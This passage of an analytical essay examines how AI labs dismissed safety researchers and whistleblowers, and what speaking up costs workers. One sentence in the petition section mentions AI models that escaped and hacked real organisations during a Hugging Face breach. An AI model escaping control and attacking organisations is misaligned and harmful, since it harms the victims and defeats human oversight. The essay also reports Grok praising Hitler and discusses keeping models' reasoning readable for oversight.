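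OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Wang replied that she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove it. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody else what was in it. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the access, but it has not publicly said what.

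On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had talked to outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

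OpenAI answered the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. The company also said it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. It later said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

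CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the company also said it agreed with the researchers about keeping models' reasoning readable. This doesn't help establish why it dismissed them, because a company can sincerely share its researchers' aims and still dismiss them, whether for leaking or as punishment for pursuing those aims with outsiders.

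Neither side has published the messages, the rules in question or Balesni's authorisation. The disappearing-messages setting may have deleted proof that there was or wasn't a leak. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Knowing when each researcher turned it on, whether a year earlier or just after hearing about the inquiry, would be more useful than knowing that they used it.

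According to Zvi, most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. But those outsiders have not seen the file either. Zvi thought the company's first statement could describe anything from a pretext to a breach so serious that OpenAI had no choice.

### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to dismiss them (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise that it would not do so in future. They sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers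 by 13 November.

The lawmakers had some reason to ask for detail. They noted that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar had left out the two employees who warned executives before the Hugging Face breach.

No reply from OpenAI appears to be public, though the company may have replied privately. Twenty members of the minority party can't force it to reply. From January 2027, when Democrats control the House, they will be able to demand documents by subpoena through its committees.

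The three researchers do not appear to have sued. This is weak evidence about the strength of their case, because only two months have passed and workers often take much longer to find a lawyer and file. They may also face a legal obstacle, because building a model whose reasoning people can't read is not necessarily illegal.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI in Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June 2026, almost nine months after the company dismissed him and three days before its owner, SpaceX, planned to list its shares. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, accuse xAI of retaliation, wrongful dismissal and unfair business practices, among other things. Kim is also suing SpaceX, which they argue took on xAI's liabilities when it bought the company.

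Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and says he lived in the office for his first four months. He built the software that thousands of workers later used to produce training data for Grok. The company promoted him in December 2024, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of its founders. The promotion makes it harder for xAI to argue that he had always been a poor employee, though it is not evidence of how well he worked in 2025.

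Kim says he then raised concerns about safety repeatedly:

- In December 2024, after xAI released an image generator, he told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that safety work had too few resources.
- In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons.
- In June 2025 he and Hendrycks began studying Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. Kim says he told Ba that the model was biased.
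- In July 2025 he proposed stricter tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions.

That July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code, while Kim's lawyers blame clumsy instructions the company added to counter what it saw as bias in the model.

Kim alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and said that AI would kill everyone anyway. He also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European rules required, and that Musk had to intervene. Ba does not appear to have responded publicly.

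Kim says that Musk wanted proper testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions. If that is true, Ba had a strong motive to keep Kim away from the company's leaders. Kim says he was going to present his findings to them in the week of 15 September 2025, and that Ba dismissed him in a meeting on the 15th. According to Kim, Ba made a series of false accusations in that meeting and then withdrew them. Financial Express, citing the lawsuit, reports that Ba told Kim they should go their separate ways.

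If a manager gives a reason for a dismissal and drops it minutes later, that damages the employer's defence, but so far only Kim has described the meeting in public. Ba left xAI in February 2026, so the company may need a former executive to explain the decision, unless he wrote down his reasons at the time.

Hendrycks could be an important witness, because Kim says he raised several of his concerns with him. xAI's lawyers would probably point out that Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before he sued. They might also mention an October 2025 post, quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*, in which Kim announced his last month at xAI with an exclamation mark and praised the systems he had helped build. The post is weak evidence against him, since few people looking for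 work announce that they were dismissed.

Kim may have more trouble with the law than with the facts. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so he relies mainly on California's general whistleblower statute, which requires him to show that he reasonably suspected a violation of law. His lawyers cite rules on weapons and consumer protection, among others, but it is harder to argue that a chatbot might one day help someone break a weapons law than that a colleague has falsified a test. The alleged evasion of European rules may not help him either, because the statute covers American federal, state and local law.

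*Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, says the statute also covers threats to public health or safety, which is broader than the statute's wording. It also notes that Kim says the dismissal cost him equity, which could greatly increase what he recovers if he wins. His July warnings came within 90 days before the dismissal, so California law would presume retaliation if a court accepts that they count as protected disclosures.

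xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No response, ruling or settlement seems to have become public since. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a lawsuit, so the companies may have filed an answer that no reporter has covered.

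### The OpenAI safety executive

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had also warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to the advocacy group Demand Progress, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. She does not appear to have sued.

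Sayidali and colleagues say she was dismissed within weeks of her objections, and they treat the dismissal as part of a pattern of silencing insiders. They also accept that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. The public evidence supports this last point better than it supports their account of the dismissal.

OpenAI would have failed the colleague if it had ignored a valid complaint because the woman he accused was a prominent critic of a product. If he complained before she objected to adult mode, her objection can't have prompted his complaint, but the company could still have punished her more harshly for objecting.

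### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Timnit Gebru

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking. By his account, he had sent three outside researchers a document on safety planning months earlier, after checking it for secrets, and people at OpenAI often shared documents this way at the time. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo in 2023 calling the company's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate. After a security incident he sent the memo to some board members, and he says HR gave him a formal warning for doing so.

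Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him outright that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. If it did, a real breach of the rules and retaliation for the memo could both have played a part. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure. It also disputed his account of the security incident, which it said happened before he joined. He does not appear to have sued.

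Zvi suggests that this case may have influenced how OpenAI treated the three researchers in 2026. OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, which gave the public something to judge and made the company look worse. A company could easily conclude that it is safer to say less, even when it has good reasons for a dismissal.

Gebru's case at Google is unusual because both sides' emails became public within days. She helped lead Google's AI ethics team and co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. In November 2020 managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google could not meet them. She also emailed a group of colleagues to criticise how the company treated women and minority staff.

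In early December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing her email to colleagues as behaviour it did not expect of a manager. She says she never resigned and that Google fired her. The emails show that she had raised the possibility of leaving, but not that she had agreed to leave that day.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that Timnit Gebru had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, though the rules required two weeks. Her team replied with internal data showing that nearly half of papers were submitted with a day's notice or less. If the data are right, Google held her to a rule that it let many others break. Google reviewed how it had handled her departure but never published the findings, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

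In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential documents out of its systems. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence that the company had mistreated Gebru. Workers who collect evidence of retaliation this way can give their employer a lawful reason to dismiss them.

### Comparing the cases

| Worker | Main concern | Time until dismissal | Employer's reason | Public evidence |
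|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and Korbak, OpenAI | Unreadable reasoning; METR's access | About one to three months | Mishandling sensitive information | Statements from both sides |
| Wang, OpenAI | Speed of AI development | Two to three months after the July letter | Accessing an executive's email | Statements from both sides |
| Kim, xAI | Weapons advice and bias | About two months after his July warnings | None made public | His lawsuit |
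| Safety executive, OpenAI | Adult mode and child safety | Weeks | Discrimination against a colleague | Press reports and a denial |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Protection against spies | Months | Leaking a document | His interview and OpenAI's denial |
| Gebru, Google | Language models and discrimination | Days after her email | She had resigned | Emails from both sides |

Most of the employers cited conduct that almost any company would be entitled to punish if it happened. Four of the seven workers in the table lost their jobs over how they handled information. This may be because safety researchers need outside experts to check their work, and every such conversation risks breaking a confidentiality rule. That risk also means that a company looking for a reason to dismiss a safety researcher will often find one.

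These are also the cases that became famous, and nobody has counted the lab employees who raised similar concerns and kept their jobs. More than a thousand people signed the July letter, so Wang's signature alone is a poor explanation for the dismissal.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A fact helps to show whether a dismissal was retaliation only if it would probably differ depending on the answer. The time between a concern and a dismissal often would not. Someone who raises a concern every month will have raised one in the month before any dismissal, whatever the reason for it. Korbak and Balesni raised concerns as part of their work, and Kim did so repeatedly, so a short gap is weak evidence of retaliation in their cases.

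Timing is better evidence when the dismissal comes just before a single unusual event, such as Kim's presentation. Even then, the most important date is when the manager first considered the dismissal. An early August email in which Ba complained about Kim's work would help xAI a great deal. It would help Kim if Ba first mentioned dismissing him the day after learning about the presentation.

The treatment of colleagues who did the same thing is probably the best evidence of all. Suppose that 40 researchers had used Signal to talk to outside safety groups, that six of them were known critics, and that the company dismissed two people, both critics. If it had picked two of the 40 at random, the chance of choosing two critics would be:

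(6/40) × (5/39) = 0.019, or about 2 per cent.

A result like that would strongly suggest that the company had singled out its critics, unless the critics had shared more sensitive material than the others. OpenAI questioned other people in the same inquiry, and it presumably knows which of them used Signal and what happened to them.

How investigators chose their suspects also matters. If they started with everyone who had access to Astra's design and narrowed the list using access records, the three may simply have been on that list. If they started with people who talked to METR, they were targeting outside contacts from the beginning, whatever they later found.

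Balesni's written authorisation, if there is one, would show which subjects he could discuss with Greenblatt and through which channels. Permission to discuss a proposal may not have covered doing so over Signal. But if managers knew that researchers talked to outsiders this way and never objected, dismissing someone for it without a warning looks much more like a pretext.

People should be suspicious when the reason for a dismissal changes over time, but not necessarily when it becomes more detailed. OpenAI has consistently said that the three mishandled sensitive information. The three say it has not explained to them in writing what that information was. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly, which it could do without revealing anything to the public.

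Outsiders are unlikely to see most of this evidence soon. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a separate case about OpenAI's safety testing, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a state with subpoena power struggles to get documents, journalists and former colleagues will find it harder.

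Kim's lawyers can demand xAI's internal messages if his case reaches discovery, though a settlement could keep them private. OpenAI's board could ask an outside lawyer acceptable to both sides to read the whole file on the three researchers and publish a conclusion that leaves out trade secrets. The lawyer would need to see the evidence against the three and how the company treated other people who broke the same rules.

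## What disclosure costs the worker and what it achieves

Research on whistleblowers in other industries is a better guide to what usually happens to someone who reports a problem than the famous dismissals are. But few of the whistleblowers studied had as much money tied up in one employer, or as few other places to work, as a researcher at a frontier lab.

### What a worker can lose

A worker who speaks up may lose:

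- The job, along with the health insurance that often comes with it in the United States.
- Unvested equity, or shares not yet earned, which at a fast-growing lab can be worth more than several years' salary.
- The right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave.
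- A good reference. A former manager can do a lot of damage without writing anything down, just by hesitating when a friend at another lab phones.
- Access to a small field. People who leave a lab lose the use of its unreleased models and computing power, and former colleagues may become wary of talking to them about work.
- Health. *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 27 Dutch whistleblowers in which 85 per cent reported severe or very severe symptoms, such as anxiety, depression or poor sleep, and 48 per cent reached clinical levels.

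Some of the 27 people in the Dutch study joined it through a government advice service. People tend to contact that service when things have gone badly, so the average whistleblower is probably healthier than this group. But a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, cited by Beri and Baker, also found that half had stress-related problems, including panic attacks and insomnia.

Visa holders are probably the most exposed, because they may have only 60 days to find a new job after losing one. In the largest study of whistleblowers' careers, those with online professional profiles took about a year on average to find a new job. AI researchers may well find one faster while labs are competing to hire them, but those on visas could still run out of time.

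Junior staff have smaller savings than senior colleagues, and fewer people outside the company know their work. At a nonprofit with a single funder, everyone could lose their jobs if a complaint leads the funder to withdraw, including the person who complained. That person may face pressure from colleagues as well as the founder.

### What happened to the people in AIWI's casebook

AIWI chose the 22 cases in its casebook from more than 70 at leading AI and technology companies, keeping those about AI safety risks or frontier AI companies. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* summarises the six in which the whistleblower is named.

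| Whistleblower | Concern | What followed | The person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Safety, and exit terms that banned criticism | OpenAI dropped the terms | Kept his equity; runs the AI Futures Project, a research group |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harm from its products | Hearings and new laws in Europe | Founded a nonprofit |
| Jack Poulson, Google | Censored search engine for China | Google ended the project | Founded a nonprofit |
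| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety at work and in its cars | Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles | Won two court cases and about £10,000; unemployed |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexual AI images | Microsoft changed the product | Still at Microsoft |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Risks of language models | Google reorganised its AI ethics work | Founded a research institute |

Krupski won in court and still can't find work, which suggests that winning a case does little to help someone resume a career. The others have mostly done well, but they are among the best-known whistleblowers in technology. Their fame helps them raise money for a nonprofit, which an annotator who loses a contract after complaining is unlikely to be able to do.

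AIWI reports that all six cases had some effect on the company. But it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and a case has to attract some publicity before AIWI can find it. AIWI also credits Haugen with significantly influencing the introduction of the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Both were already in draft when she went public in October 2021, so she could have influenced their content and passage but not their introduction.

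AIWI is inconsistent about whether all six tried internal channels first. Its announcement suggests that they did, but the casebook says that a majority did, and it lists only external channels for Haugen and the "Right to Warn" group.

The "Right to Warn" letter counts as one case, although seven people signed it under their own names. At least five of the seven have since held good jobs in the field, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, and Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind. This is evidence that criticising one lab need not end a career at the others. But all seven were skilled researchers or engineers in a hiring boom, and the six anonymous signatories may have thought they faced greater risks.

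### The sixteen anonymous cases

AIWI's other 16 cases reached the press between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI finds six patterns in them:

1. Labs were cutting safety teams and testing.
2. Several companies failed to protect children.
3. Military and government contracts went ahead without visible internal oversight.
4. Companies tried to deter leaks and criticism.
5. Public claims differed from what staff saw.
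6. The same companies kept appearing.

These patterns describe what insiders alleged about companies but don't show how the insiders fared. A source whom the employer never identified would look the same as one who quietly lost a job a month later.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* also uses the word "insider" loosely. Sources in two cases included senior Pentagon officials and a former Pentagon contracting official. In another case, about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics, many sources were named. The collection therefore overstates how often lab employees leaked safety concerns.

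The best evidence that an anonymous report can work is a case involving Meta. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. The source's identity hardly mattered because the document itself was the proof.

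Other effects that AIWI lists are doubtful, because some of these events would probably have happened without the articles that preceded them. AIWI includes a French police raid on xAI's offices days after a Washington Post article, but police are unlikely to have planned a raid that quickly. It also lists about 600 layoffs at Meta among the consequences of reports about a disappointing model.

### How often retaliation follows a report

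Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases. The sources left some cases unclear, so the lower figure assumes that none of these involved retaliation and the higher figure that all of them did. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37 per cent), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent), and four people received death threats.

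Whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43 to 57 per cent of the cases and helped it in 17 to 30 per cent. Beri and Baker's example of someone who gained is Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million after exposing pollution by a gas and electricity company. She did not work for that company, so her success is weak evidence of how an employee would fare.

Other studies give very different rates of retaliation.

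| Study | Who was in it | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian study of 46 organisations | Staff who reported wrongdoing | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 41% |
| The same | The same | Any negative repercussion | 81% |
| Global Business Ethics Survey, 2023 | Employees who reported misconduct | Any retaliation | 46% |
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | Any retaliation | 57–67% |
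| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued over fraud against the US government | Any retaliation | 79% |
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 employees who exposed corporate fraud | Dismissal, forced resignation or significantly changed duties | 82% |

The Australian figures come from *Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing*, a newsletter article by the anti-corruption agency IBAC. The 2023 figure comes from Compliance Podcast Network's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey*. Both sources rely on workers' accounts of their own treatment, and a worker may mistake a fair but badly timed review for retaliation, or never learn that a manager blocked a promotion.

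The rates tend to be higher in samples of people who fought their employer publicly. An engineer whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to sue and won't appear on a list of famous whistleblowers. For an ordinary internal report, 40 to 50 per cent is therefore probably a better starting estimate than 80 per cent. The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for people thinking of speaking out, quotes a study in which 69 per cent of whistleblowers lost their jobs or had to retire, a figure that could frighten someone who only wants to email the compliance team.

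The Australian research also found that negative repercussions fell by half when someone assessed the risk of reprisals early. Fewer than a tenth of the people who reported wrongdoing said that anyone had assessed this risk at all. Organisations that make such assessments are probably better employers in other ways too, so the assessments may not explain all of the reduction, but they are easy to try. An official policy seemed to make little difference by itself, whereas support from managers mattered a great deal. The sector also made little difference, and the study included nonprofits, so small AI safety organisations should not assume that their good intentions protect their staff.

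### What becomes of whistleblowers' careers

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) is the most informative study of whistleblowers' careers. It tracked up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. More than a third of the employees said their companies had fired them.

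Dey and colleagues found professional profiles for 89 of these people. Of the 89, 52 per cent moved to a job as good as their old one or better, 10 per cent moved to a worse one, and 21 per cent became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, 42 per cent were working in a different industry. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile, so these results probably overstate how well the group fared.

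Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and a similar age who had held similar positions at the same company. One, five and ten years later, the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower, a difference of about $5,500 to $6,500. The true loss could easily be larger, because the researchers estimated income from the median for each person's neighbourhood. Someone who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing.

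*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, notes that most of the loss fell on rank-and-file staff and that managers lost little. The whistleblowers could also expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years. A lab employee who warns about a dangerous model usually cannot expect a reward.

It is hard to say which way the results would differ in AI. An accountant who exposes fraud at a hospital can apply to thousands of others, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. But the AI industry pays well and is short of skilled workers, and AI safety groups may regard a dispute with a lab as a point in someone's favour. Devin Kim, for example, became president of the Center for AI Safety after xAI dismissed him.

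### A worked example of the financial risk

In an illustrative example, a worker has $1 million, of which $850,000 is equity that the employer could cancel, and thinks speaking publicly carries a 25 per cent chance of losing all the equity. The 85 per cent share held in equity matches what Kokotajlo said he had at stake, and the other numbers are invented.

The expected loss is the average over many such gambles:

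0.25 × 0.85 = 0.21, or 21 per cent of the worker's wealth.

The average loss is about $212,500, so someone who cared only about averages would pay up to that amount to remove the risk. Most people would pay more, because losing money hurts more when there is little left. Economists often describe this with logarithmic utility, under which halving a person's wealth hurts equally whether it falls from $1 million to $500,000 or from $100,000 to $50,000.

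To find what this worker would pay, let *w* be the share of wealth that, if held for certain, would feel as good as taking the gamble:

ln(*w*) = 0.75 × ln(1) + 0.25 × ln(0.15)

*w* = 0.15^0.25 = 0.62

The worker would therefore give up 38 per cent for certain, or about $378,000, to avoid the risk.

The figures differ because the expected loss counts every dollar equally, while logarithmic utility gives each dollar more weight as wealth falls. The worker's wealth would have to halve about 2.7 times to fall to 15 per cent of its starting level. A quarter of that is roughly 0.7 of a halving, which would leave the worker with 62 per cent. The extra $165,000 or so is what the worker would pay to avoid the uncertainty.

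When less is at stake, the worker would pay only slightly more than the expected loss to avoid the risk. For a 25 per cent chance of losing a fifth of one's wealth, the expected loss is 5 per cent of wealth, and the worker would pay 5.4 per cent.

The example also ignores future pay. If the worker counts $2 million of future earnings as wealth, the equity is only 28 per cent of the total, and the amount they would pay falls from $378,000 to about $240,000. This may be why someone who expects to find another good job can take a risk that would frighten a colleague with the same savings but less certain prospects. The amount would rise again if speaking up also threatened those future earnings.

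A fund could in principle use the difference between the two figures by promising to replace the equity of many such workers. It would pay out about $212,500 per person on average, for protection that each of them values at $378,000. In practice, the people who joined would probably be those most likely to need it. AIWI directs workers to organisations that offer legal defence grants, but these cover legal costs and don't replace $850,000 in shares.

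### Comparing the options

| Option | Likely cost to the worker | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | None at first; possibly guilt later | None, unless someone else speaks |
| Internal report | Often small, but many people report bad treatment | A quick fix if a manager supports it; otherwise often nothing |
| Anonymous report | Low in a large group, high in a small team | Strong if documents prove the claim; weak if it depends on one person's word |
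| Public resignation | The job, unvested equity and inside access | Attention for days or weeks; seldom a specific fix |
| Lawsuit | Years of stress, publicity and possibly legal fees | May recover pay and reveal documents; seldom removes the danger |
| Joint statement | Low if many people sign | Political pressure for something that most signers can accept |

Gallup found that only 43 per cent of employees who knew of unethical behaviour had reported it. The main reasons for not reporting included a belief that nobody would act (22 per cent) and fear of retaliation (20 per cent). Stronger legal protection would therefore help with only part of the problem. People also need some evidence that earlier reports led to a fix, which is another reason for labs to publish the results of reports.

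It is hard to tell from whistleblower studies whether internal reports work. In the False Claims Act cases, the employees who sued said their companies mostly ignored the problem and opened an internal investigation only 6 per cent of the time. But workers whose companies fixed the problem had much less reason to sue. An internal report is usually the best first step if the people who receive it are not the ones it accuses, and if the worker knows the deadlines for taking the matter outside the company.

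A worker can resign publicly only once. The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson drew public attention within days, and their former employers had to answer for their general approach to safety, but neither resignation led to a decision about a particular model that outsiders could check. People who resign are still bound by confidentiality agreements, so they may have to describe their worries in general terms, which makes them easier to dismiss.

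Lawsuits are better for recovering what a worker has lost than for making a model safer. The congressional watchdog GAO reports that federal findings in retaliation cases have led to reinstatement, back pay and damages. A settlement can compensate the worker without changing the model, and a lawsuit is almost certainly too slow to stop a launch next month.

Workers can also use these options in sequence. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, and more than four fifths made their last report outside it. A worker who starts internally can still use the other options later, but the employer may then know whom to suspect if a story appears in the press.

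### The July 2026 "pacing" petition

Besides protecting the people who sign them, joint statements let workers find out how many of their colleagues agree. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition lab employees published on 28 July.

The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It argued that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control, and that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone.

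The list of names grew from more than 1,100 to 1,386 and included Jasmine Wang, who later lost her job at OpenAI. In a post quoted by Zvi, she guessed that the list covered 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees, which would mean roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total.

An early count by Andrew Trask produced a much lower share. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Trask divided the signatures at three companies by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google, including DeepMind, or about 4 per cent overall.

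The LinkedIn figure for OpenAI is probably too high. It puts the company at 10,473 employees in July, more than double its reported size in March and well above the headcount it planned for December. If OpenAI has between 4,500 and 8,000 employees, its 350 signatures represent 4 to 8 per cent of staff. The overall share across labs depends mostly on who counts as a lab employee, especially at Google and Meta, where most staff don't build frontier models. Support was uneven across the labs. Nearly half of the early signatures came from Anthropic, and xAI was absent.

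Signing was also unusually safe, because junior employees who signed were agreeing with leaders at their own labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition is therefore good evidence that many lab workers want the option to slow down, but it is only weak evidence that they feel free to criticise their employers.

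Broad support also limited what the petition could say. It did not mention human extinction or any company's failures, although OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach only the week before. Signers who wanted to go further could add a personal comment. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival required coordination to slow it down. Only 76 comments accompanied the first 1,171 signatures.

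The petition's political effect is hard to separate from the breach's. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the petition within a week, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), but he also cited the models that had escaped and hacked real organisations. Some of the petition's aims also predated it. Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The petition probably made it easier for politicians and executives to support pacing openly, but it did not commit any company to act.

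Fewer people would sign a statement that asked their employer to cancel a launch. Executives would probably refuse the request, and each signer would be taking more of a risk. Organisers could reduce that risk by holding the names in escrow until an agreed number of people had signed.

### Staying to influence a lab from inside

Some worried employees decide they can do more good by staying. They can see test results before a launch, suggest better safeguards and argue with the people who make the decisions. If they leave, someone less careful may take their place. Colleagues also take their warnings more seriously, knowing that they understand the systems and have something to lose.

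The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had achieved a good deal while working there. A commentator quoted by Zvi described them as central to the petition, to METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and to the effort to agree on a standard across labs for keeping models' reasoning readable. The commentator admires them, but outsiders could hardly have done this work without help from employees.

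Critics reply that the company decides how long such influence lasts. After the dismissals, Pamela Mishkin warned lab employees that they could lose their jobs at any moment and that the company could break its commitments about how it would use their research. Safety staff may also make a lab look more responsible than it is, which helps it recruit and reassure governments. People waiting for shares to vest also have a financial reason to believe, perhaps sincerely, that staying is right.

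Staying makes most sense for people who can name a decision they have changed or have a realistic chance of changing soon. Someone who has spent a year writing memos that nobody acts on has much less reason to stay, however senior they are. For those who stay, their standard for staying can slip a little with each launch. Employees can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them resign, such as a launch that skips a promised test, and giving a copy to a friend who holds no shares in the company. They should leave out anything confidential.
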